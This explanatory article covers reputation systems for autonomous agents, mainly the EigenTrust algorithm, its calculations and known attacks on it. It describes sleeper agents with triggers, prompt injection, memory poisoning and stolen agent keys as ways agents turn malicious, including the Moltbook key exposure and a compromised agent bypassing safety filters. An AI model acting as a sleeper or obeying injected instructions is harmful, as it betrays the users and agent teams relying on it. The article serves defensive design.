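# Reputation among autonomous agents: EigenTrust and the problem of agents compromised mid-task

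## Reputation, transitive trust and agents that turn

A reputation system collects reports on how members of a community have behaved, combines them into scores, and shows the scores to anyone deciding whether to deal with a stranger. The auction site eBay made the idea familiar by letting buyers and sellers rate each other after a sale and showing a public total beside each name. Computer scientists have since applied the idea to autonomous agents, programs that act on somebody's behalf and deal with other programs without a person approving each step. Many of the newest agents run on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. They work in teams, hire one another and pass one another instructions, so each needs a way to judge the others. Each also has the harder task of noticing when a partner with a good record starts to do harm.

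### From private records to a shared score

Much of the vocabulary comes from EigenTrust, an algorithm published in 2003 for peer-to-peer file sharing. In a peer-to-peer network, users' computers ("peers") download files directly from each other, and almost anybody can join anonymously. Malicious peers were answering nearly every search with decoy files. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, proposed identifying malicious peers rather than fake files, because a malicious peer can produce unlimited fakes.

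In EigenTrust, a peer's local trust value for another peer is the number of good downloads it has had from that peer minus the number of bad ones. If peer A has fetched ten genuine files and two fake ones from peer B, A's local trust value for B is 8. In a large network, most pairs of peers have never dealt with each other, so they have no experience to judge each other by. EigenTrust therefore combines everyone's local trust values into a single global trust value for each peer, which the whole network can use. Ratings from peers with higher global trust values count for more in this calculation.

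A stranger who acts on A's experience relies on transitive trust. If you trust A, and A reports well of B, you have some reason to trust B. Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, warned that this holds only under conditions. Alice may trust Bob to look after her child, and Bob may trust Eric to fix his car, but that doesn't mean Alice should trust Eric with her child, or even with her car. To trust Eric with the car, she needs Bob to know about mechanics and to give her his honest opinion of them. Jøsang calls trust in Bob's recommendation referral trust, and trust in Eric's ability to do the repair functional trust. A sound chain has referral trust at every link except the last, which has functional trust. He accepts that working systems may have to ignore the distinction, because the data are often missing and the mathematics becomes unwieldy.

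In EigenTrust, a peer earns its score by supplying genuine files, and the same score sets the weight of its ratings of other peers. Kamvar and colleagues justified this by openly assuming that peers that are honest about files are likely to be honest in their ratings too. That seems reasonable for ordinary users, but it is a poor assumption about an adversary who knows how the scores work. The same paper describes "malicious spies", which earn a good score and use it to vouch for accomplices that supply fakes. The spies themselves supply only genuine files, so downloading from them never exposes them. The assumption can also fail without malice, since an agent that writes good code may be a bad judge of other agents' code.

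### Prediction and deterrence

Reputation can be used to predict behaviour and to deter bad behaviour. Prediction relies on past behaviour as evidence about future behaviour, so it works when behaviour is stable. This use closely fits a definition of trust that Jøsang discusses, from the sociologist Diego Gambetta, as the subjective probability that another party will do something on which one's own welfare depends. Reputation also deters bad behaviour because a seller who expects tomorrow's buyers to read today's rating has a reason to ship the goods, whatever the seller's character. This works when the agent wants future business and cannot easily escape a bad reputation.

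Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, modelled when deterrence is strong enough for agents that sell services. An agent in their model has a reputation level, which is how good its ratings are, and a maturity, which is how much evidence stands behind them. Both raise *v*, the volume of business that clients entrust to the agent. An honest agent earns a fee *f* on each unit of *v* and bears the cost of doing good work. A dishonest one takes a larger share *θ* of *v* once, pays a cost *κ* to get back into business, and carries on with a damaged reputation or a new identity. Leaving aside the cost of quality and any deposit that the market demands, cheating pays better than honesty in the current period when

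(*θ* − *f*) × *v* > *κ*

The left side grows with reputation, because the standing that makes an agent worth hiring also raises the amount it can steal. The prospect of losing future income deters it from stealing.

Whether an agent gains by cheating depends heavily on its patience. Suppose, for illustration, that it handles a volume of 100 per period, earns a 5 per cent fee, can steal 50 per cent of the volume and must pay 10 to re-enter. Cheating nets 40 at once, against 5 for honesty. If the agent values each period's income at 95 per cent of the one before, a steady 5 per period is worth 100 in total, and cheating is more profitable only if the fresh start that follows is worth more than about 63. At 80 per cent, the honest income is worth only 25, so the agent cheats.

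An agent gains less from starting over under a new name when the old one is hard to shed. A conventional platform can suspend an account, keep its history and demand identity documents. An agent on a public blockchain may face none of these measures. Gatta and colleagues mainly apply their model to ERC-8004, a standard proposed for the Ethereum blockchain in August 2025, which gives each agent a lasting identifier and a public log of feedback without tying that identifier to an accountable person or firm. In their model, an agent that cheats sometimes does better by keeping its name, because it can keep the maturity of its record and one bad rating may move its average only a little. They conclude that forcing a cheat to start again with no record is a stronger discipline than letting it keep its name.

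### Three ways to turn

A turn is the moment when a well-behaved agent starts to act maliciously. All turns look alike from outside at first, because an agent with a good record begins to do harm. But turns differ greatly in who decides to do the harm and who bears the consequences.

Some agents are malicious from the start but wait to attack. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies these sleeper agents in teams of LLM agents. A sleeper does its routine work properly, gains trust, and attacks only when a trigger appears, such as a particular pattern in a query. Its good record is accurate, but it was built before the trigger appeared, so it is of little use in predicting what the agent will do afterward. The threat of losing that reputation is a weak deterrent, because whoever planted the sleeper built the reputation intending to sacrifice it in the attack.

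Other agents are honest for as long as honesty pays, then exploit the reputation they have built. Gatta and colleagues model this behavior, one form of which is called a "rug pull" in blockchain markets. Deterrence can work well against it. A market can make betrayal less profitable by making re-entry expensive or by holding a deposit it can confiscate.

The third kind is takeover, in which an attacker gains control of an agent that was honest and would otherwise have stayed honest. The attacker can do this through prompt injection, which means placing text in a web page or message that the agent follows as if it were a legitimate instruction. The attacker can also plant false notes in the agent's memory that it later relies on, or steal the credentials it uses to prove its identity.

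Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, came close to a mass takeover of this last sort in early 2026. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security firm Wiz, reproduces part of an exposed database record for an agent named KingMolt. The record included the key to the agent's account and its 502,223 points of "karma", the site's reputation score. Fortune (2026) put the number of exposed keys at around 1.5 million. An attacker with a key could post and send messages as the agent without having to trick the model behind it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes these keys as in effect an agent's proof of identity, and notes that anyone holding one could have injected malicious instructions under the agent's name. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the data before the site secured it. It is also unclear how much the karma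 was worth, since KingMolt had only 18 followers.

EigenTrust would have been vulnerable in the same way. Kamvar and colleagues wanted users to stay anonymous, so they attached reputation to an opaque identifier such as a username. Whoever controls the identifier can use its reputation.

Reputation also fails to deter an attacker who takes over an agent, because the inequality above assumes that the same party receives the gain and bears the loss. The attacker still gains *θ* × *v* but gives up no fee income, while the victim bears the damaged reputation, the cost of re-entry, the lost future business and any deposit the market confiscates. The attack is therefore profitable whenever the gain exceeds the cost of breaking in, and a better reputation increases that gain. The threat of losing reputation is still useful because it gives owners a reason to guard their keys and screen what their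 agents read.

That leaves reputation only as a way to predict behavior, and those predictions also start from a misleading record. The old ratings describe how the agent behaved under its owner's control. The only evidence of how it behaves now is what it has done since the takeover, which at first is very little. Its partners must also decide how to treat an agent that may itself be a victim. Removing the attacker might restore an honest agent to its former conduct, whereas a sleeper has no honest state to return to.

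### Why LLM agents act on each other's output

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model plans and takes actions, often through tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Several agents can work as a team, where one may draw up a plan, another write the code and another test it. Li and colleagues ran their experiments on teams that generate and evaluate code. Each agent has its own memory and depends on the others' messages for the parts of the job it did not do. Dividing the job saves no work if each agent redoes the others' parts before accepting them. The messages are ordinary text, so a model can receive another agent's findings and instructions in the same paragraph.

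Li and colleagues describe how a single compromised agent can pass malicious instructions to others and bypass safety filters in exchanges that look legitimate. They also cite earlier work with epidemic models, which found that toxic content spreads faster when every agent can talk to every other. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) adds that an agent can spread errors without being hostile, if it hallucinates false statements and the others use its output without scrutiny.

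*Trust-Gated Capability Control* draws on recent work on a "Trust-Vulnerability Paradox", in which higher trust between agents improves their success at the task but also increases over-exposure and lets agents drift beyond what they are authorised to do. If this is true generally, telling all the agents to trust each other less would make the team safer but less effective, so the team needs a way to withdraw trust from a particular member at a particular moment.

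### How file-sharing scores reached AI teams

Research on cooperating software agents is older than EigenTrust. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the distributed artificial intelligence of the 1980s and the multi-agent systems of the 1990s, which studied how autonomous programs could negotiate and coordinate. The paper's publication counts show work on agent communication languages peaking in 2003, the year EigenTrust was published, at about 44 in every 100,000 computer science works. For years afterwards, these agents remained largely in research prototypes and closed systems.

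That changed with LLMs, and by the same measure, work on "agentic AI" reached about 273 per 100,000 in 2025 and 807 in the first five months of 2026. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (November 2024) provided a shared standard for connecting agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (April 2025) provided one for agents from different makers to find and communicate with each other. An agent could now plausibly encounter an unfamiliar agent during its work, so the file-sharing researchers' question became a practical one for AI.

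The DynaTrust paper, from March 2026, links reputation to agents that turn. Li and colleagues reviewed the existing defences for teams of LLM agents: restricting who may talk to whom, controlling access to memory, auditing, and having agents debate until they agree. They criticised them as static and passive, and wrote that the defences "lack a Dynamic Trust Model" to adapt to agents that "become compromised mid-task", meaning agents that turn while working on a job with others. In the same sentence, they cited the EigenTrust paper for the dynamic trust model.

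The citation fits only loosely. EigenTrust scores change as ratings come in, and in the 2003 simulations the network recomputed them after every 50 rounds of queries. But a local trust value sums all past ratings, counting the oldest download as much as the latest, and no rule responds to a sudden change in conduct. Kamvar and colleagues describe a simple alternative, eBay's score, which sums only the last six months' ratings, but they define their own sum without a time window.

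The 2003 EigenTrust paper also did not test peers that turn malicious after behaving well. Every malicious peer in its threat models follows one policy from the day it joins. The nearest case is a peer that sends a virus in place of every hundredth file, but that rate is constant, and the paper states that EigenTrust does not address it. Li and colleagues could take from the paper the principle that agents should earn trust by their conduct. To change trust during a task, they instead used a Bayesian update in which a failure counts for much more than a success.

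## How EigenTrust computes a score

EigenTrust's rule for weighting ratings is circular, because it weights a peer's ratings by that peer's global trust value, which depends on other peers' ratings. Kamvar and colleagues solve this by starting with provisional scores, recalculating every score from the others, and repeating until the scores stop changing. With three agents, the calculation can be done by hand.

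### From ratings to shares

In the formulas below, *s*ᵢⱼ is peer *i*'s local trust value for peer *j*, the number of good downloads *i* has made from *j* minus the number of bad ones. A download cut off partway counts as bad.

Adding up these sums across the network would not work. A malicious peer could report a value of a million for an accomplice, and even honest sums are hard to compare. *Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Alexa's tutorial on the algorithm, compares a newcomer that gives a supplier a value of 10 after ten good downloads with a peer that gives another supplier 1,000 after 2,000 good downloads and 1,000 bad ones. The second supplier has the higher value, although it is less reliable.

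EigenTrust therefore converts each peer's sums into shares. It replaces negative sums with zero, then divides each sum by the rater's total:

*c*ᵢⱼ = max(*s*ᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(*s*ᵢₖ, 0)

Peer A's local trust value for peer B was 8. If its value for C is 2, its value for D is −6, and it has never dealt with E, its positive values add up to 10. A therefore gives 0.8 of its trust to B, 0.2 to C and none to D or E. A peer's shares always add up to 1, so it cannot gain influence by reporting bigger numbers.

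### Asking friends, then friends of friends

A can learn about other peers by asking the ones it trusts and weighting their answers by how much it trusts them. Its second-hand trust in peer *k* is

*t*ᵢₖ = Σⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ *c*ⱼₖ

where *i* is A and *j* runs over everyone A might ask. If B gives half of its trust to D, and C gives D a tenth, A's second-hand trust in D is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. This is an odd result, because A itself has had more bad files than good ones from D. The conversion to shares turned A's −6 into a zero, and the formula then used only the opinions of A's friends.

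A can go on to ask its friends' friends, and then their friends. Let *C* be the table with *c*ᵢⱼ in row *i* and column *j*, and *C*ᵀ the same table with rows and columns swapped. Each round of asking multiplies A's list of trust values by *C*ᵀ. In a well-connected network, every peer that keeps asking arrives at the same list, whichever friends it began with. Multiplying that list by *C*ᵀ leaves it unchanged, so it is an eigenvector of *C*ᵀ, which gives the algorithm its name. The numbers in the list are the global trust values.

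### The role of pre-trusted peers

Malicious peers can trap this simple procedure. If they give trust only to each other, any trust that reaches the group stays there, and more can arrive with each round. Kamvar and colleagues counter this by directing some trust to a few pre-trusted peers in every round:

*t*⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = (1 − *a*) *C*ᵀ*t*⁽ᵏ⁾ + *a* *p*

Here *t*⁽ᵏ⁾ is the list of scores after *k* rounds, and *a* is a constant between 0 and 1. The list *p* divides one unit of trust among the pre-trusted peers, for whom Kamvar and colleagues suggest the network's designers or its first few members. With four of them, each has 0.25 in *p* and everybody else has 0. The calculation starts from *p* and stops when a further round changes the scores by less than some small amount. The final scores satisfy

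*t* = (1 − *a*) *C*ᵀ*t* + *a* *p*

A peer's score thus comes from the peers that rate it well, plus a fixed amount if it is pre-trusted. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026), a design for large networks of AI agents, still uses this formula but recalculates *p* for each topic the agents work on.

If a peer has downloaded nothing or has no positive record with anybody, the formula for *c*ᵢⱼ would divide zero by zero. EigenTrust uses the list *p* for that peer's shares instead, so all its trust goes to the pre-trusted peers. The peer could also trust everyone equally, and *PageRank beyond the Web* (Gleich, 2014) discusses this option for web pages without links. In a file-sharing network, however, equal trust would give part of every newcomer's trust to malicious peers.

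### Three agents, worked in full

Suppose that three agents have each had 50 good outcomes with each of the other two, and no bad ones. Every local trust value is 50, so each agent gives half of its trust to each partner. Agent 1 is the only pre-trusted peer, and *a* is 0.2. The formula becomes:

*t*₁ = 0.8 × (*t*₂ + *t*₃)/2 + 0.2

*t*₂ = 0.8 × (*t*₁ + *t*₃)/2

*t*₃ = 0.8 × (*t*₁ + *t*₂)/2

Agent 1 starts with all the trust. In round 1, it passes 0.8 to its partners, 0.4 each, and receives its grant of 0.2. In round 2, agent 1 receives 0.8 × (0.4 + 0.4)/2 = 0.32 from its partners and its grant of 0.2, for a total of 0.52. Agents 2 and 3 each receive 0.8 × (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.24.

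| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.520 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 3 | 0.392 | 0.304 | 0.304 |
| 4 | 0.443 | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| Final | 0.429 | 0.286 | 0.286 |

Algebra gives the final scores directly. The scores add up to 1, so *t*₂ + *t*₃ equals 1 − *t*₁, and the first equation becomes *t*₁ = 0.4 × (1 − *t*₁) + 0.2, which gives *t*₁ = 3/7. Agents 2 and 3 share the remaining 4/7 equally, so each has 2/7.

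The three agents have identical records, so agent 1 leads only because of its grant. A larger *a* widens the lead. OpenRank, an open-source project that includes an EigenTrust implementation, sets *a* to 0.5, which would give agent 1 a score of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each.

### The random walk and PageRank

A peer's score is also the fraction of time that a program moving randomly between peers would spend at that peer in the long run. At each step, the program usually picks its next peer at random according to the current peer's shares, so from peer A it goes to B with probability 0.8 and to C with probability 0.2. With probability *a*, it instead jumps to a pre-trusted peer. In the three-agent example, it spends three-sevenths of its time at agent 1.

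When *a* is 0.2, the program jumps once every five steps on average, so it rarely gets far from the pre-trusted peers before it returns to them. Writing the final scores as a sum makes this exact:

*t* = *a* [*p* + (1 − *a*) *C*ᵀ*p* + (1 − *a*)² (*C*ᵀ)²*p* + …]

The first term is the grant, which makes up 20 per cent of the trust in the network. Trust passed along one rating makes up 16 per cent, trust passed along two makes up 12.8 per cent, and so on. A score therefore depends on how closely chains of good ratings connect a peer to the pre-trusted peers. A peer that no chain reaches scores zero, even if its own circle rates it highly. OpenRank's code removes such peers before the calculation starts.

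Google's PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links between them, uses the same kind of walk. Gleich describes a surfer who tosses a coin on each page, follows a random link on heads and jumps to a possibly unrelated page on tails. PageRank's surfer normally chooses evenly among a page's links, but Alexa points out that EigenTrust's walker favours peers with larger trust values. EigenTrust's walker also jumps only to pre-trusted peers, while PageRank's surfer can typically jump to any page.

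Restricting the jumps in this way turns PageRank into what Gleich calls a localised measure, which ranks everything by its importance relative to a chosen starting set. EigenTrust's scores are "global" because everybody uses the same list, but the list measures trust from the pre-trusted peers' position. Without the jumps, EigenTrust is even closer to PageRank. *Zoo of Centralities* (2025), a catalogue of ways to measure a node's place in a network, notes that if plain links replace the ratings, EigenTrust is the same as PageRank with a damping factor of 1, meaning the surfer never jumps.

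### Why the scores settle

The simple procedure may never settle on fixed scores. If two agents trust only each other and one starts with all the trust, their scores alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1) forever. If a network has two groups that never deal with each other, each group keeps the total trust it started with, so the result depends on an arbitrary choice of starting values.

The term *ap* removes both problems. If two different lists of scores go through the same round, both receive the same grant, so it cancels out of the difference between them. The rest of the difference is multiplied by 1 − *a*, and *C*ᵀ cannot enlarge it, because each peer only divides up the trust it already has. Each round therefore multiplies the difference by at most 1 − *a*. There can be only one final list, since another round would have to leave two final lists unchanged and also bring them closer together.

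Gleich's error bound for PageRank also applies to EigenTrust. If the calculation starts from *p*, the total error after *k* rounds is at most 2(1 − *a*)ᵏ. This puts the error below 0.01 after 24 rounds when *a* is 0.2, and after eight rounds when *a* is 0.5. The bound does not depend on the number of peers, so a network of a million needs no more rounds than a network of a hundred for the same guarantee, although each round takes more computation.

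Calculations often settle faster than the bound guarantees. In the three-agent example, each round multiplies the size of the error by 0.4 rather than 0.8, and the scores alternate between too high and too low. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, Kamvar and colleagues found that the scores had almost stopped changing in fewer than 10 rounds. Their table of simulation settings lists no value for *a*, so it is hard to tell how much of that speed came from the jumps and how much from the pattern of ratings.

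A very small *a* weakens the guarantee. Gleich calculates that at *a* = 0.01, the scores could take up to 3,656 rounds to reach the full precision of ordinary computer arithmetic. With a large *a*, the scores settle quickly but depend more on who is pre-trusted and less on the ratings.

Kamvar and colleagues explain convergence slightly differently, writing that the jumps make the matrix irreducible (the walker can get from any peer to any other) and aperiodic (the walker does not get locked into a cycle). The claim about irreducibility is too strong when only a few peers are pre-trusted, because the walker can never reach a peer that nobody on its route trusts. The scores still converge, because the argument about shrinking gaps does not require every peer to be reachable.

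Some networks do not need the jumps. *EigenBench* (2025), a method for comparing the values of language models, has the models judge each other's answers and runs EigenTrust on the results without any pre-trusted models. Each model gives every model at least a little trust, so the walker can always get from one to another and the scores settle. Most peers in a file-sharing network have never interacted, so the walker cannot always do this there without the jumps.

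### What normalising discards

Converting the sums into shares makes the calculation possible, but it loses information. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that a peer's shares do not distinguish a partner that has treated it badly from one it has never met. Peer A gives zero to both D, which sent it six more bad files than good ones, and the stranger E. Once D's share is zero, sending A more bad files cannot lower it, so the share does not reflect how badly D has behaved.

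Karma3 Labs' *Local Trust*, a guide for developers who use EigenTrust, recommends clipping at zero for applications that should trust no one by default. For those that need to express distrust, it suggests computing one EigenTrust score from positive ratings and another from negative ones, then combining them. This would preserve the bad records, but the developer would have to decide whose negative ratings to believe.

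The shares are also relative, so they rank partners without showing whether any of them is good. If each of the three agents in the example had 50 good outcomes and 49 bad ones with each partner, instead of 50 good and none bad, every local trust value would be 1 instead of 50. Every share would still be one half, and the final scores would still be 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7, even though the team would be failing almost half the time.

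Because the shares must add up to 1, when one partner's share rises, another's must fall. If A has ten more good downloads from B, its local trust value for B rises from 8 to 18 and B's share rises from 0.8 to 0.9. C's share falls from 0.2 to 0.1, although C has done nothing. Awasthi and Singh (2016), in *Absolute Trust*, point out a practical drawback: a peer that changes one rating must also update and send out its shares for everyone else it has rated.

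Awasthi and Singh also show how normalising can favour a mediocre peer over a better one. In their example, five peers rate each other on a scale on which higher is better. One peer has received two ratings, both 0.6, while another has received four, none above 0.4. When the ratings are aggregated as in EigenTrust, the peer with the 0.6 ratings comes last and the other comes first. This happens partly because one rater had rated only two peers, at 0.4 and 0.2, so normalising turned its 0.4 into two-thirds of the trust it had to give.

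Relative scores are most dangerous when only malicious peers answer a request, because the user can see which peer ranks highest but not that all of them should be refused. Awasthi and Singh instead take a weighted average of the ratings a peer has received, which always lies between the lowest and highest rating, and then adjust it for the raters' standing. *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (2026), which reviews EigenTrust's successors, notes that such absolute scores make it possible to classify peers directly.

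Shares also don't show how much evidence they are based on. If a peer has made only one good download, it gives the supplier all of its trust, just as it would after a thousand good downloads from that supplier alone. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) identifies this as a general limitation of methods such as EigenTrust and PageRank, which cannot express how uncertain the underlying information is.

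### Computing scores without a central server

A central server that knew every rating could run the calculation directly. A peer-to-peer network has no such server, so Kamvar and colleagues divide the work. The formula for a single peer *i* is

*t*ᵢ⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = (1 − *a*)(*c*₁ᵢ*t*₁⁽ᵏ⁾ + … + *c*ₙᵢ*t*ₙ⁽ᵏ⁾) + *a* *p*ᵢ

Only peers that have downloaded from *i* contribute to the sum. In each round, each of them sends *i* its current score multiplied by the share it gives *i*. Peer *i* adds these up, applies the formula, and sends each peer it has downloaded from that peer's share of the new score. Most peers have dealt with only a few others, so they handle few messages. For very active networks, Kamvar and colleagues suggest limiting how many local trust values each peer may report. In preliminary simulations, EigenTrust worked about as well with such a limit.

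In this version, only the pre-trusted peers need to know that they are pre-trusted, which makes them harder for an attacker to single out. Their scores do not necessarily identify them either, since in the simulations they scored above average but rarely had the highest scores, unlike agent 1 in the small example.

A peer that calculates its own score can lie about it, so the secure version assigns the calculation to several other peers, called its score managers. The network chooses them with a hash function, which turns an identifier into a seemingly random number but always gives the same number for the same identifier. The number marks a point in an imaginary space divided among the peers, and the peer responsible for that point becomes a score manager. Using several hash functions gives each peer several managers. In the paper's example, three functions applied to peer 1's identifier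 select peers 2, 3 and 6.

Each manager collects the ratings that its assigned peer has given and received, and exchanges partial results with the managers of other peers until the scores settle. Anyone who knows a peer's identifier can locate its managers and ask them all for the peer's score. If the managers report different scores, the majority's score counts. When a manager leaves the network, it hands its records to a neighbour.

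Kamvar and colleagues argue that the arrangement makes cheating difficult. A peer cannot become its own manager because it cannot choose its position in the space, and managers cannot deliberately help a friend because they do not learn whose score they are calculating. Kamvar and colleagues claim only that cheating is unlikely to succeed, and they warn that a single group controlling more than 40 per cent of the network could influence the results.

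Adding managers helps much less when a large share of the network is malicious. Suppose that each peer's managers are chosen at random. If 10 per cent of the network is malicious, the chance that most of a peer's managers are malicious is about 2.8 per cent with three managers and about 0.9 per cent with five. If 40 per cent of the network is malicious, the chance is about 35 per cent with three managers and about 32 per cent with five.

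Score managers protect only the calculation. Honest managers that receive false ratings will calculate a misleading score correctly and agree on it unanimously.

### Choosing a partner by score

The simplest way to use the scores is to download from the highest-scoring peer that has the file. Kamvar and colleagues tested this in a simulated network of 20 honest peers and found that one peer attracted more and more of the downloads, because each good download raised its score. A different peer led each time they ran the simulation, so early luck partly determined which one it was.

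The EigenTrust paper favours choosing a peer at random, with probability proportional to trust. If the peers that answer a request have scores *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, the chance of choosing peer *i* is *t*ᵢ divided by the sum of those scores. Under this rule, the peer that had been coming to dominate the network handled only 8 per cent of the downloads, and the paper's measurements showed that the rule was just as effective at avoiding fake files.

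New peers start with a score of zero, so a rule that chose peers purely in proportion to their scores would never pick them, and they could never earn trust. Kamvar and colleagues therefore reserve a 10 per cent chance for peers with a score of zero. If all three agents from the example and a newcomer answer a request, the newcomer has a 10 per cent chance of getting the job, agent 1 has about 38.6 per cent, and agents 2 and 3 have about 25.7 per cent each. If the chosen peer supplies a fake, the user removes it from the list and chooses again. The 10 per cent figure is a compromise based on experience, because peers with a known bad record can also have a score of zero and benefit from the same chance.

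A network can also reward high-scoring peers with faster downloads or better connections. At the time, as many as a quarter of the peers on the file-sharing network Gnutella shared no files. Rewards would give such peers a reason to share and encourage honest users to delete fakes they had downloaded by accident and might otherwise pass on.

Finally, a peer can combine the global scores with its own experience:

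*t*(personal) = *d* *t* + (1 − *d*) *c*

Here *c* is the peer's own list of shares, and *d*, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the global scores receive. Kamvar and colleagues intended this blend to let a peer avoid a partner that serves everyone else well but has treated it badly, but it does so only partly. Suppose that C, D and E all have a global score of 0.1 and that A sets *d* to 0.5. A gives a share of 0.2 to C and no share to D, which has repeatedly sent it fakes, or to E, a stranger. C ends up with a score of 0.15, while D and E both end up with 0.05. A is three times as likely to choose C as D, but it is just as likely to choose D as E. To avoid D in particular, A would have to check its original ratings.

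*Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that several AI agents maintain together, keeps more of this information by combining the EigenTrust score with a score for each agent's direct record. The direct score is the agent's good outcomes divided by all its outcomes, with older outcomes counting less. Bad outcomes therefore lower an agent's combined score even after its EigenTrust share has reached zero.

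## Collusion, false identities and the choice of trusted peers

EigenTrust gets its ratings from the peers it ranks, and some of those peers may lie. Kamvar and colleagues described six attacks on their own algorithm, labelled A to F, and simulated the first four. Later researchers reused these attacks to test possible successors and found weaknesses that the 2003 experiments had missed.

### The simulated network

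Most of the attack simulations had 60 ordinary honest peers, three pre-trusted peers and a malicious group of varying size. Each file search passed from neighbour to neighbour for up to seven steps. The searching peer then picked at random, weighted by trust, from the peers that answered, and picked again if it received a fake. Kamvar and colleagues compared the results with a network in which peers picked purely at random.

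The EigenTrust simulations made conditions hard for honest peers. Each malicious peer joined by connecting to the ten best-connected peers, while ordinary peers began with two neighbours. Malicious peers also answered a large share of the most popular searches. Honest peers made mistakes, such as mislabelling a file, so 5 per cent of downloads were bad even without attackers.

The simulations assumed that the network calculated every score correctly, even when malicious peers made up 70 per cent of it. In practice, a malicious group with more than 40 per cent of the peers could outvote honest score managers, so the results for larger groups hold only if somebody trustworthy calculates the scores.

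### Why a ring of liars gains so little

Attackers in model A work alone. They always send fake files, and when rating other peers they give credit for fakes and take it away for genuine files. With EigenTrust running, about 10 per cent of downloads were bad, which Kamvar and colleagues attribute mostly to honest mistakes.

In model B the attackers know each other from the start and form a ring, each giving all its trust to the next. The ring hardly helped them. When 40 per cent of peers were malicious, about 10 per cent of downloads were fake if peers used EigenTrust, compared with about 87 per cent if they chose whom to download from at random.

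This result is due to the pre-trusted peers. Honest peers have received only fakes from the ring, so no chain of good ratings leads from the pre-trusted peers to the ring, and by the formula its members should score zero. They get work only through the 10 per cent chance reserved for peers with a score of zero.

Without pre-trusted peers, the calculation has to start by giving every peer equal trust. A ring containing 40 per cent of the peers starts with 40 per cent of the trust and never passes any to peers outside it. If honest peers that have not yet rated anyone spread their trust evenly, the ring gains more in every round. When Kamvar and colleagues left out the pre-trusted peers, they confirmed that collusion greatly raised the attackers' scores.

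Even with pre-trusted peers, a ring can profit once honest peers give it any trust at all. Suppose that honest peers give it a fraction *ε* of their trust, and that its members pass trust only to each other. If *T* is the ring's total score, then

*T* = (1 − *a*) [*T* + *ε* (1 − *T*)]

which gives *T* = (1 − *a*)*ε* / [*a* + (1 − *a*)*ε*]. With *a* at 0.2 and *ε* at 1 per cent, the ring ends up with 3.8 per cent of all trust. Had its members passed their trust back to honest peers, they would have had only 0.8 per cent. Hoarding multiplies what they receive by almost five, and a smaller *a* would multiply it further.

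Traupman (2007), in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, called EigenTrust's claimed resistance to collusion false, because every member of a clique gained when all of them gave each other top ratings. This finding and the 2003 results can both be right, because collusion multiplies existing reputation, and Kamvar and colleagues' ring, unlike the attackers in Traupman's simulated market, had none. Traupman's finding is more worrying for a team of AI agents, where a compromised member usually has a record of good work.

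### Buying trust with honest work

Attackers can get that first bit of trust by behaving well some of the time. Kamvar and colleagues called this camouflage (model C) and tested it with 20 malicious peers among 53 honest ones. The attackers kept their ring but also sent genuine files at a fixed rate. They did the most harm when half of their uploads were genuine. At that rate, 28 per cent of all downloads were bad.

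Kamvar and colleagues argued that the strategy forces attackers to supply many genuine files. In one run, attackers that sent genuine files 30 per cent of the time got 5,000 fakes through, but had to supply 1,850 genuine files to do it. Raising the genuine share beyond 20 per cent added more good uploads than bad ones. An attacker that sends mostly fakes eventually loses every positive local trust value, because its bad files outnumber its good ones.

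That last argument no longer holds once more than half of the files an attacker sends are genuine. An attacker that sends 60 genuine files and 40 fakes to the same partner has a local trust value of 20 with that partner. After ten times as many downloads at the same rate, the value is 200. The attacker can continue indefinitely, and its trust value will keep rising even though it is still sending fakes.

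Nine years later, Fan, Liu and colleagues examined in *EigenTrust++* how camouflaged attackers' scores change during the calculation. When attackers sent genuine files 90 per cent of the time, their scores rose from round to round and overtook those of honest peers. Each round carried more trust into the attackers' ring, where it stayed.

In model D, spies send only genuine files and vouch for accomplices that send only fakes. Kamvar and colleagues tried ten mixtures of 40 attackers in a network with 63 honest peers. To cause 5,000 bad downloads, the attackers had to upload about 400 genuine files when they used spies and more than 1,000 when they used camouflage. The researchers concluded that an attacker would probably prefer spies.

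The comparison is rough because the spy experiment had twice as many attackers as the camouflage experiment, which may partly explain why the attackers needed fewer genuine uploads. Kamvar and colleagues also report that the mixture with no spies caused almost as many bad downloads as the others, with about 100 genuine uploads. But nobody in that mixture supplies genuine files, so they may have meant the mixture with one spy. Either way, attackers with few spies seem to have caused nearly as many bad downloads as attackers with many.

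In Model F, a peer sends a virus once in every hundred uploads. After 100 downloads its local trust value is 98, close to the 100 of a perfect record. Kamvar and colleagues did not simulate this attack and left it unaddressed, noting that people mostly traded music and films, which rarely carry viruses. Agents that exchange code cannot assume that their files are as safe.

Kamvar and colleagues held every attacker to one policy throughout. They also discarded the opening stretch of each run and measured the network after it had settled. Their percentages therefore describe a network whose peers have had time to learn which others to trust. The percentages don't show how long that takes, or how much harm a trusted peer could do after turning malicious but before its score fell.

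### One false identity is enough

In a Sybil attack, one attacker runs many false identities. In the simple version that Kamvar and colleagues discussed as model E, an attacker brings thousands of peers into the network and replaces each one with a new peer after it sends a single fake file. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2007) uses the term "whitewashing" for dropping an identity with a bad reputation and starting again with a new one.

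The attack exploits the 10 per cent chance that EigenTrust reserves for peers with a score of zero. It also hurts honest newcomers, who depend on the same chance. If one honest newcomer and 999 false ones answer a request, the honest one has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting the job.

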